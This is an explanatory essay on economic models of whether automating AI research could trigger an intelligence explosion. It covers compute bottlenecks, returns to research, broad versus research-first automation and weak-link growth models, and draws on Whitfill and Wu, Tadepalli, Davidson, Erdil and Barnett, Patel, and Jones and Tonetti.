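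The disagreement is about the elasticity of substitution (σ) between researchers' work and the computing power they use for research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate σ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years, and Whitfill and Wu compared this change with the change in computing power per employee. A larger shift toward computing power suggests that it can replace researchers' work more easily.

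The simpler of their two estimates treats computing power itself as the input and gives σ = 2.58, so researchers and computing replace each other easily. The other counts the experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. It gives σ = −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The two versions give different results because the price of computing fell while the price of a large experiment rose. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but the largest models need a hundred times as much of it, an experiment on that scale costs ten times more. Over the decade, companies put a growing share of their research budgets into computing. If they were buying computing power, they spent more on it as it got cheaper, which buyers do when they can easily substitute it for something else.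 But if they were buying large experiments, the price was rising relative to wages, and buyers spend a growing share on something in that case when they have no good substitute for it.

The choice between the versions matters because the condition for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires r above 1, as usual. If σ is below 1, the supply of computing power limits research effort, and an explosion would need ideas to get *easier* to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have set off an explosion on their own. With σ at one half and equal weight on both inputs, for example, an unlimited number of AI researchers would only double research effort. Better algorithms wouldn't raise the limit either. They make experiments more efficient, but also the largest models, so the number of experiments at that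 scale stays the same.

The data are too weak to choose between the two answers. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct record of how much computing went to research, so they applied one ratio to every company and year, based on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for the same year, in which experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing and final training runs took 10%. The two figures may define research differently. But if the ratio changed much over the decade, the finding that researchers are useless without more experiments could be badly wrong. The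 opposite finding depends on how computing prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1.

Better evidence would come from inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing or, much more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers and the same chips. It would also help to know how reliably small experiments predict what works in the largest models. Researchers can already make some of these predictions from very small experiments, and AI might find ways to make better ones.

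### Cheaper researchers and more capable ones

The standard model uses a single measure of research effort, which implies that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli illustrates this with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Under the standard model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

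Tadepalli's alternative separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much research a given amount of computing yields on those tasks, so it includes doing the same task better. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks ever faster but still has to wait for humans to do theirs. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks, and the total supply of AI labor doesn't grow. Whichever improves more slowly limits overall progress, so each needs its own version of r to be above 1.

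Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth, chiefly one based on the fall in the computing needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. They imply that AI becomes about 2.5 times more efficient each year, while research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

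Measuring capability is harder because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's tests of the length of tasks AI can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only humans could still do, based on how people's working time is divided between shorter and longer tasks. After removing the part of the trend that came from additional computing, Tadepalli calculates returns of 3.45, well above 1.

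All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a plausible range. Capability passed its threshold in 85% of them and efficiency in 56%. Both passed in 49%, and only those simulations produced an explosion. The result is close to half because the central estimate for efficiency is almost exactly at the threshold, so small changes in the inputs can move it above or below. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

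The simulations are more useful for identifying the most important quantity to measure, which is the rate of efficiency progress. Published estimates range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year. Capability exploded in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing the rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

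The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so it does not account for Whitfill and Wu's problem. It also assumes that humans will always do some tasks, which makes it a poor guide to what would happen after full automation. If AI became far better than any human at judging which ideas to pursue, the model would represent this only as greater efficiency, whereas such judgment drives much of the takeoff in *AI 2027*.

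### How strong the loop is now

The loop can sustain itself without full automation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much each improvement in AI would have to help researchers for this to happen, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI. By their figures, making algorithms 2.7 times more efficient raises the index by about 6.5 points. If r is about 1, those points have to multiply research effort by 2.7 to produce the next improvement of the same size, which is about 15% per point.

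Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on how much engineers at AI companies say AI helps them. So in September 2026 the loop was probably still too weak to sustain itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger. METR later estimated that Anthropic was making progress at twice its historical rate. That fits this picture but doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because companies were also adding chips and staff.

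Even a loop that crossed it might soon stall. AI helps most where results are easy to check, such as speeding up the code that runs a model on its chips. If that code already runs at half the best possible speed, AI can make it at most twice as fast. Progress would jump and then slow down, unless AI also became good at work that is harder to check, such as designing new kinds of model. Cunningham and colleagues think such "growth spurts" are likely.

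They also describe what amounts to a lopsided takeoff, separating the *narrow* abilities that improve algorithms from the *broad* abilities that raise economic output. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI research could accelerate without AI's usefulness elsewhere growing any faster. This might happen if AI surpassed humans at improving algorithms but lacked the data to learn other practical work. Cunningham and colleagues admit that the division is too clean. The narrow abilities would probably extend to much of mathematics and programming, and progress there could eventually spill over into other work.

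### When the loop includes the whole economy

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson and colleagues add the rest of the economy to the loop. The amount of AI labor in their model depends on how efficient the software is, how much computing a dollar buys, and how many dollars people spend on chips. AI can raise all three. It can improve software and chips through research, and it can raise output, which pays for more chips. Growth accelerates without limit if each doubling of AI labor leads, through all these routes together, to more than one further doubling. This gives their *explosion condition*:

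$$f_Y + \frac{f_S}{\beta_S} + \frac{f_H}{\beta_H} + \frac{f_A}{(1-\alpha)\beta_A} > 1$$

Each $f$ is the share of tasks that AI does in one part of the economy: $f_Y$ in producing goods and services, $f_S$ in software research, $f_H$ in research on computer hardware, and $f_A$ in research on all other technology. Each β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find in that kind of research. Capital's share of income is α, so labor's share is 1−α, about 0.6. Dividing by 1−α accounts for the extra machines and buildings that people invest in when technology improves.

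If λ is 1, meaning that researchers don't duplicate one another's work, r is 1/β. Davidson and colleagues use a β of 0.2 for hardware, which means that each doubling of research effort has historically produced about five doublings of computing per dollar. Suppose AI does 20% of the tasks in hardware research and nothing else. Doubling AI labor then raises research effort by a fifth of a doubling. Five times a fifth is one, so computing per dollar doubles, which doubles AI labor again and is just enough to sustain the loop.

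| Where AI does the work | β | Value of the term at full automation | Share needed if AI works only there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods and services | none | 1 | 100% |
| Software research | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Hardware research | 0.2 | 5 | 20% |
| Other research | 3.1 | 0.54 | Can't reach the threshold |

The shares in the last column bring the sum exactly to 1, the threshold above which growth accelerates. Fully automating software research therefore only brings the economy to that point. If AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, the terms add up to about 7.5 times that share, so 13% is enough to reach the threshold. In their column on the paper, Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8% of tasks everywhere would double long-run growth.

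The 13% figure depends mostly on how rapidly chips have improved in the past. If ideas for better hardware became as hard to find as ideas for better software, with a β of 1, the threshold would rise to 28%. The formula also assumes that better designs and more money immediately produce more computing, ignoring the years it takes to build chip factories and power plants. The condition is therefore a better guide to whether growth could eventually accelerate than to how soon people would notice.

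How far AI research could pull ahead of the physical economy also depends on β, and defensible values give very different answers. If β is 1 for software, r is 1, and AI research can't accelerate for long without better chips or more money from the wider economy. If r is between 1.2 and 1.9, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, software research could explode on its own.

### The six-year simulation

The explosion condition helps explain why output reaches infinity within six years in the simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to recent trends in AI. AI does all software research, which contributes 1, and 5% of tasks everywhere else, which add about 0.33, three-quarters of it through hardware. The total of about 1.33 is well past the threshold for an explosion. An economy only just past the threshold could take many decades to reach infinite output.

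Growth in the simulation becomes extremely fast within six years. After that, the equations no longer describe anything real, since output cannot be infinite. Taken literally, the result would mean a short lag between the explosion in AI research and faster growth in the wider economy.

But the simulation leaves out bottlenecks by setting σ at 1, so that more AI labor can always make up for a shortage of human labor. If AI does 5% of the tasks in producing goods and services, a millionfold increase in AI labor doubles output, and further increases keep raising it. If σ were one half instead, even unlimited AI labor would raise output by only about 11%, including the gains from moving the freed workers to other tasks. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti build a growth model around this kind of bottleneck.

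Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks are important but argue that automation can outpace them. As AI learns more tasks, fewer remain for humans and the ceiling on output rises. With σ at one half, output can reach at most four times its starting level when humans still do half of all tasks, 16 times when they do a quarter, and 400 times when they do a twentieth. If AI takes over new tasks fast enough, the ceiling rises quickly enough that growth can still explode. They call their result "a statement about possibility", which is fair, since the mathematics shows that automation could outpace the bottlenecks but not that it will.

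The outcome depends on how quickly AI learns the remaining tasks, and the evidence on that speed is very uneven. Tadepalli could estimate it for AI research because METR had timed skilled people on a set of software and research tasks. Nobody has a comparable record for nursing or construction, where companies would also have to build capable robots before AI could take over much of the work.

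## Growth records and the case for broad automation

*AI 2027* and most similar forecasts have AI take over research first and ordinary work later. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue the reverse in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully take over research and development (R&D), and they expect ordinary jobs to go on producing most of AI's economic value after that. This would make a lopsided takeoff unlikely, because the wider economy would already be changing fast by the time research exploded.

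The heads of the leading AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, expected AI's effect on scientific progress to "surpass everything else". In response, Erdil and Barnett argue that research has contributed less to past growth than people assume, that research jobs are harder to automate than they look, and that automating AI research alone probably wouldn't make AI progress explode. They still think broad automation could eventually make the economy grow ten times as fast as it does today, or faster.

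### Research's share of past growth

Between 1988 and 2022, US labor productivity grew about 1.9% a year. Total factor productivity (TFP) grew about 0.8% a year, and BLS attributes about 0.2 percentage points of that to research funded by private firms.

Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens measured how productivity responded in the long run to significant changes in research budgets at five US federal agencies since the Second World War. *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023) attributes about a quarter of TFP growth, or another 0.2 points, to government-funded research. Erdil and Barnett therefore credit research with 0.4 points in total, which is half of TFP growth but only about 20% of labor productivity growth. Capital deepening supplied roughly half of labor productivity growth, and much of the rest came from better management, practice on the job and the spread of know-how between firms.

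The figure for private research leaves out the inventing firm's own share of the benefit. If a firm develops a better battery, it earns money from selling the battery, and other firms learn from the design. The estimate in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D)* (2025) covers only what the other firms gain. The bureau's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) counts the inventing firm's gains under capital, at about 0.1 points a year. Fieldhouse and Mertens, however, lowered their estimate for public research to a fifth of TFP growth in a December 2025 revision.

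| Percentage points of growth a year | Erdil and Barnett, 1988–2022 | With the later figures, 1987–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Private research: gains to other firms | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Private research: gains to the firm itself | Left out | 0.1 |
| Public research | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| All research | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Labor productivity | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Research's share | About 20% | About 25% |

These corrections barely affect the argument. A more serious problem is that the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes how valuable research is instead of measuring it. Its *Research and Development Contributions and Stocks in the Total Economy* (2018) multiplies the yearly growth in the stock of accumulated research by an assumed rate of return, 30% for private research and 10% for public research. In 2016 the private stock grew by about $55 billion, or 0.3% of the economy's roughly $17 trillion output. At a 30% return,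 that contributes about 0.1 percentage points of growth. Assuming a 60% return would have doubled the estimate.

For public research, the 10% return BLS uses implies a contribution to growth of only 0.05 percentage points a year. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated from data that the return on nondefense research is 140–210%, and they found a contribution more than three times as large. If BLS has underestimated the contribution of private research by a similar factor, the 20% figure is far too low.

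Growth accounting also credits new machines to capital even when research made them worth buying. Davidson and colleagues allow for this in their explosion condition by dividing by labor's share of income, about 0.6. The same adjustment turns Erdil and Barnett's 0.4 points into about 0.67, or 35% of labor productivity growth. A 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues assumes that research drives all TFP growth, in which case research would account for about 70% of labor productivity growth after the same adjustment.

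Erdil and Barnett call Bloom and colleagues' assumption unsupported. They accept that the data might understate the effects of research, but they doubt that research explains most of the variation in TFP between countries and periods, because so many other things affect it. That is a fair objection to the 70% figure, but it does little to support 20% over, say, 40%.

### Ordinary work as the larger prize

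The *elasticity of output* with respect to an input is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. For labor in the United States it is about 0.6, so 10% more labor raises output by about 6%. Erdil and Barnett think labor's elasticity is probably about five times that of research, which would put research at 0.12. Under Bloom and colleagues' assumptions, the research elasticity is about 0.3, similar to capital's but half of labor's. Erdil and Barnett's intuition is that AI creates the most value by automating whatever the economy already pays the most for. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor.

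They check the low figure for research against what companies spend. Capital deepening accounts for about 50% of productivity growth and private research for about 10%, so if companies invest wherever returns are highest, they should spend about five times as much on capital as on research. Actual spending fits this, at about $5 trillion a year on capital and $1 trillion on research. But the match may be a coincidence, because the 10% measures gains to other firms, which a company has little reason to consider when it sets its research budget. The gains a company keeps are about 0.1 points from research and 0.8 from other capital, which implies that the ratio should be closer to eight to one.

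Another weakness of the elasticity comparison is that it uses equal percentage increases. Raising all labor by 10% takes about 20 times as many workers as raising research labor by 10%, which matters a great deal while AI workers are scarce. The table below compares putting the same number of AI workers entirely into research with putting them entirely into ordinary jobs. The table assumes that the research workforce is one-twentieth the size of the ordinary workforce, the elasticities stay constant, and an AI worker can replace a person in either kind of job.

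| AI workers as a share of today's workforce | Output if all do research (elasticity 0.12) | Output if all do research (elasticity 0.3) | Output if all do ordinary jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.09 | 1.23 | 1.03 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 500% | 1.7 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| 5,000% | 2.3 | 7.9 | 10.6 |

The first AI workers add much more to output in research than in ordinary jobs, even with the low elasticity. Ordinary jobs overtake research once AI workers number about three-quarters of today's workforce with the low elasticity, or about 18 times today's workforce with the high one. The comparison overstates the value of research, because its benefits take years to arrive and its elasticity covers laboratories and equipment as well as people. Still, research could be the best use of a small number of AI workers, even if a large number would be better used in ordinary jobs.

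Erdil and Barnett also expect AI to be used for ordinary work first because a company captures only part of the benefit of its research, and selling AI for office work may pay better. This argument is convincing for most research, but less so for an AI company working on its own models. A better model immediately gives the company an advantage over its rivals, and the company can keep the method secret.

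GDP may also be the wrong measure of AI's value. A $20 course of antibiotics adds $20 to GDP, even if it saves the life of someone who would have paid thousands for it. Economists call the difference *consumer surplus*. Governments may also want military research for reasons unrelated to output.

Barnett replied to such criticism that the thesis is about economic output and doesn't make technological progress unimportant. He added that progress also depends on infrastructure, tools and the many people who turn an invention into something others can use. This is a strong reply for medicine, since a promising molecule helps nobody until someone has tested, made and delivered it. But it leaves out the value of the cure itself, and a fairly small amount of automated research could matter more to patients than a large rise in GDP.

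### AI research as an exception

An average over all past research is a poor guide to any one field. According to Davidson and colleagues' figures, returns to research have been about 15 times as high in computer hardware as in the rest of the economy. If AI research is closer to hardware, automating it could have effects that the growth record doesn't indicate.

Erdil and Barnett take the possibility of a software-driven explosion seriously. They would consider it about as likely as not if AI research needed only researchers' effort. But it also needs experiments, and they suspect that more effort can't easily replace those. They point out that, of the fields they examined, AI has had both the fastest growth in computing for experiments and the fastest software progress, each around three- to fourfold a year. Perhaps the growing number of experiments drove the progress.

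Erdil and Barnett illustrate how strong the limit could be with an estimate from US manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labor and capital is about 0.7. If the same value applied to researchers and experiments, with equal weight on both, even an unlimited number of AI researchers would multiply research effort only about fivefold. They calculate that an explosion would stop before software became ten times more efficient.

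Factory workers and machines are only loosely comparable to AI researchers and chips, and Erdil and Barnett admit that all of this evidence is low quality. Whitfill and Wu later tried to measure the elasticity directly and got values from about zero to 2.58, so the manufacturing figure could be too high or much too low.

They also argue that software libraries, coding assistants and laboratory machines had already automated large parts of research by 2025 without dramatically accelerating science. This argument was reasonable then but is weaker now. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled, mostly because of AI, and earlier tools didn't produce that kind of acceleration. A doubling is still far short of an explosion, and it could stall if experiments become the limit.

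### The work of a medical scientist

Erdil and Barnett think most research jobs need much more than reasoning tasks such as forming hypotheses, analyzing data and writing code. They took the 14 tasks that O*NET, a US survey of occupations, lists for medical scientists and judged whether AI could do each one using only language, logic, mathematics and coding.

| Importance (out of 100) | Task | Reasoning alone? |
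|---|---|---|
| 92 | Handle toxic materials safely | No |
| 91 | Evaluate the effects of drugs, gases, pesticides and microbes | No |
| 87 | Plan and direct studies of disease and treatment | No |
| 87 | Prepare and analyze organ, tissue and cell samples | No |
| 82 | Standardize doses and manufacturing procedures | Yes |
| 78 | Develop research methods and instruments, and present findings | No |
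| 78 | Teach medicine and laboratory procedures | Yes |
| 77 | Study human and animal health | No |
| 75 | Write journal articles | Yes |
| 75 | Write grant applications | Yes |
| 73 | Investigate the causes and spread of disease | No |
| 70 | Operate microscopes, spectrometers and similar equipment | No |
| 67 | Work with health departments and industry on safety standards | Yes |
| 60 | Advise doctors, educators and others | Yes |

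Six of the 14 passed, but only one of those was among the five most important. Erdil and Barnett then had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations and found a similar pattern. Many tasks required someone to be physically present, and others required skilled use of a computer over a long project. They conclude that by the time AI can do all of this work, it will already have taken over many jobs that are more routine.

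They acknowledge that the labels are guesses, and "no" covers very different obstacles. Someone has to be in the laboratory to prepare a tissue sample. Planning a study mostly takes judgment, coordination and the ability to keep a long project on track, which AI could acquire without a robot body. If AI learned to do that kind of work, it could do perhaps ten of the 14 tasks, and the remaining four would still require physical work.

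Another limitation of the table is that it describes medical scientists, while an intelligence explosion would come from automating AI research. AI researchers don't handle toxic materials or slice tissue. They do nearly all their work on computers, though it requires long projects and good judgment about which experiments to run. The table is therefore good evidence that medical research will be slow to automate, but weak evidence about AI research. One would expect this difference between the two fields in a lopsided takeoff.

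### Which jobs go first

Erdil and Barnett predict that AI's takeoff will be "diffuse and salient", meaning that automation will spread across many industries and most people will notice it. In their account, larger computing systems gradually let AI do more kinds of work, and companies use it wherever it helps. Waves of automation disrupt the labor market and change public opinion. Economic growth and progress in medicine and technology speed up dramatically only afterward. Most of that acceleration comes from AI doing ordinary work, including building the infrastructure that experiments need.

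In a lopsided takeoff the order is reversed. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be automated early partly because its results are easy to measure and companies have data on their own work. There are other reasons too. AI researchers are very well paid, so replacing them could be worthwhile even while AI workers are expensive to run. Few regulations require a human to do the job. Mistakes also do less harm than in most jobs, such as surgery. A system that proposes 100 changes to a training method, 99 of them useless, can still be valuable if tests pick out the good one.

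Erdil and Barnett make a testable prediction that large numbers of people will lose their jobs to AI before AI research takes off. By November 2026, AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, but economic statistics didn't yet show job losses on that scale. So far, events more closely fit the scenarios in which AI research accelerates before the wider economy. That could change, since nobody has fully automated AI research and a company could still deploy the same agents in offices everywhere before anyone does.

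### The debate in November 2026

Erdil and Barnett agreed about the order but disagreed about timing. In a discussion while both were at Epoch AI, Erdil thought AI would take more than 30 years to raise growth substantially, and Barnett thought it would take 10 to 15. Erdil then co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel around that time that artificial general intelligence was still three decades away.

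Erdil now works at Google DeepMind and expects change sooner. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), recorded with Kokotajlo and published on November 27, Erdil gives a median date of 2040 for full automation. He and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly over whether something like ten years of progress could happen in six months with a fixed supply of chips and roughly fixed data, apart from what AI generates itself. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

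Patel had expected a sharper debate, but both guests thought that even the lower probability was high enough to require a serious plan. Erdil's figures still imply only a one-in-five or one-in-ten chance of a lopsided takeoff in the next three years. Erdil's predictions for 2027 are uneven in a similar way. They include AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam, and robots that can do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Such robots would be noticeable in a home but couldn't build one.

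Patel changed sides more sharply. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel was "moderately bearish" about the short term. AI companies were paying suppliers to build separate training exercises for skills such as using a web browser or making a financial model in Excel, which Patel argued would be pointless if AI were close to learning the way people do. Earlier in 2026, Patel would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

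As of November 13, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to match or exceed the best human experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's progress in mathematics. In about two years, it had gone from struggling with high school competitions to solving one of the field's most famous problems, mostly through persistence and by connecting ideas from different areas.

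Patel thinks these strengths matter even more in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, and settling conjectures gives them only part of it. AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or a model smarter, and they can find out by running it. Ord had objected that AI shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel answered that AI had solved a great problem without doing either. His answer is good if AI research consists mostly of well-defined problems, but weaker if the hardest part is deciding which problems to work on.

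One critic, Cindy Wu, raised a version of this worry, arguing that someone has to define a score that captures what people want, and supply training data, before AI can improve that score. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel replied that AI research already has useful scores, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar game. On data, Patel cited a study done with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, which compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, and the data improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially.

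This bears on Erdil's doubt about fixed data. Machine-learning researchers made those improvements without expertise in other fields, so automated researchers might make them too. But the study covers the text used in models' initial training. Much of what an electrician or a nurse knows has never been written down, and better filtering can't recover it.

Patel accepts that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve a famous mathematical problem but can't do the job of Patel's video editor. He claims that progress in AI research spreads to other abilities, as it did between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and that automated research could fit a similar improvement into a single year. Christiano went further in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), arguing that AI trained entirely inside a data center could still become so capable that people would have little chance of competing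 with it. If so, AI wouldn't need to work its way through ordinary jobs first, contrary to what Erdil and Barnett's account suggests.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan also takes self-improving AI seriously, but argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no milestone inside a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. That is compatible with most of what Patel expects. Patel's 2030 date is for AI that matches the best experts, and a hospital would still have to connect that AI to patient records, decide who is liable for its mistakes, and find people or robots to carry out its instructions.

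## Models in which slow tasks hold the economy back

A hospital with perfect diagnostic software would still need people to draw blood, move patients and clean the operating rooms. Economists call a task a *weak link* if output requires it and it improves slowly, so that it limits total output. Their standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed, however well the other parts worked. If much of the economy depends on weak links, AI research could explode while output rises only modestly for years. The size of the rise and the length of the delay depend on how easily firms can work around the slow tasks and how soon machines take them over.

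### The value of infinite software

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, write output as a sum over tasks, much as Aghion and colleagues did:

$$Y = \left(\sum_i \alpha_i Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}, \quad \sigma < 1$$

Here $Y$ is total output, $Y_i$ is the output of task $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the importance of that task. The formula is easiest to understand when σ is one half, because it then becomes

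$$\frac{1}{Y} = \sum_i \frac{\alpha_i}{Y_i}$$

This is like the time a driver needs for a delivery route. Each term is the time spent on one leg, so making a leg instantaneous removes only that leg's time.

In a competitive economy, each term's share of the sum equals that task's share of GDP. Software is about 2% of US GDP. If AI made software infinitely abundant and nothing else changed, the sum would shrink to 98% of its old size, and output would rise to 1/(1−0.02) times its old level, a gain of about 2%, or one year of ordinary growth. If the people and equipment now used for software then moved to other tasks, each would have about 2% more to work with, and the total gain would be about 4%.

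For a group of tasks that makes up a share $s$ of GDP, infinite productivity multiplies output by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

If the freed workers and machines move to other tasks, the exponent becomes 1/(1−σ). The table shows the results for σ = 0.5 and for σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer.

| Share of GDP with infinite productivity | σ = 0.5, nothing moves | σ = 0.5, freed inputs move | σ = 0.3, nothing moves | σ = 0.3, freed inputs move |
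|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 720 |

Most of the gain comes from perfecting the last tasks. If σ is one half and freed inputs move to the remaining tasks, perfecting the first half of tasks makes the economy four times as large. Perfecting the next 40% makes it another 25 times as large, and the 9% after that adds a factor of 100. An AI system that can do half of all work would therefore deliver only a tiny part of the possible gain.

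The 2% figure is a poor guide to what AI software could do, because better software would take over work that the statistics now count as accounting, design or law. Jones and Tonetti also consider infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, output rises by just under 20%. This assumes the displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved into the remaining human tasks while machines stayed where they were, the same formula would give a gain of almost 50%.

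The value of σ matters even more. At σ = 0.75, perfecting cognitive work would more than triple output, even if no workers moved to other work. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 partly because most economy-wide estimates of how easily capital replaces labor lie between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that σ between individual tasks must be lower than the economy-wide value, because the economy-wide estimates also include firms automating more tasks in response to high wages.

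Computers provide more direct evidence. Their share of US business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. When an input keeps getting cheaper but its share of income falls, that suggests σ is below 1. The figures come from a 2024 release, so they miss most of the recent boom in AI data centers, which may have pushed the share back up.

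### What automation did for past growth

Jones and Tonetti also looked at how much automation had contributed to growth since 1950. In their model, firms assign each task to people or machines, whichever cost less. A firm switches to machines when the costs are equal, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterward, because machines keep improving at the task and people mostly don't. A building owner who replaced an elevator operator with a control panel may have saved little in the first year, but the panel got cheaper and the operator's wage would have gone up.

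No agency records what share of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In a typical year, they took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

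Combining these estimates with official data, Jones and Tonetti find that machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. People's productivity at their tasks barely improved. For example, a college graduate without a computer is probably not much faster at inverting a matrix today than a graduate was in 1950.

They then imagined that firms had stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950, while the existing machines kept improving at their historical pace. At least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (TFP) through 2023 would have disappeared. As in the software example, improving the machines that do a fixed set of tasks soon adds very little, because the other tasks limit output.

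This result suggests that AI could matter a great deal for growth, but mainly by taking over new kinds of work. An intelligence explosion that made AI vastly better at mathematics and programming but little else would resemble the imaginary economy in which machines improved but never got new tasks. Output would start to grow faster once the better AI could also run machines in kitchens and on building sites.

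The 87% figure depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of past automation, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT estimated, the 3.6-point advantage of machines could have been as small as 0.1 points, and most of the result would disappear. The choice of σ matters less. Even at σ = 0.1, freezing automation in 1950 would have eliminated at least 57% of TFP growth.

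### An explosion that takes decades

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti made automation depend on research. A richer economy pays for more research, which improves machines. Better machines let firms automate more tasks, which makes the economy richer still. They ran this loop at two speeds.

In the slow version, machines everywhere keep improving at their historical pace. Growth rises from 2% to about 2.5% a year over several decades, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at constant growth. Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers are preliminary, and two months earlier, in a January 2026 draft, they put the gain at 19%.

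In the fast version, machines in every industry improve as quickly as machines in the computer industry have. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. In a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) presented an even faster run called "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the long-running growth in the number of transistors on each chip. In that run, growth reaches 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040, when incomes are 3.2 times what they would have been on the old trend.

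The simulations start in 2020, and the fastest one begins with growth of 4.7% a year, more than twice the long-run US average. The real economy has not followed it, so its dates are better read as years after machines everywhere begin to improve like computers. Double-digit growth would then take between 10 and 20 years. If this improvement starts in 2030, double-digit growth would begin in the 2040s.

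The strength of the loop comes down to one number, Φ. If Φ is above 1, growth accelerates without limit. Jones and Tonetti show that it is roughly

$$\Phi \approx \frac{g_L + \frac{x}{1-\sigma}}{g_Y}$$

where $g_L$ is how fast people improve at their tasks (0.5% a year), $x$ is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and $g_Y$ is the growth rate of total output (3%). With σ at 0.3 and $x$ at its historical 1.7%, Φ is just under 1. With $x$ at 4%, as in the computer industry, it is about 2.

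The historical economy is therefore very close to the threshold. By the same formula, raising σ to 0.5 would put Φ at 1.3, and halving the rate of automation would reduce it to about 0.6. Neither input is known precisely enough to tell whether growth at the historical pace of automation would eventually explode. But growth would accelerate very slowly if Φ were only a little above 1. Even when Φ is 2, the explosion takes about 40 years from the start of the simulation.

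Growth in the very long run depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. Suppose 5% of tasks always require people. With σ at 0.3, infinite productivity in the other 95% would multiply output by 3.6, and growth would then fall to the rate at which people improve. If machines can do every task, growth explodes. But in the slow version, the economy's path for the next 75 years is almost the same in both cases, so whether some jobs will always need humans hardly affects the length of the lag.

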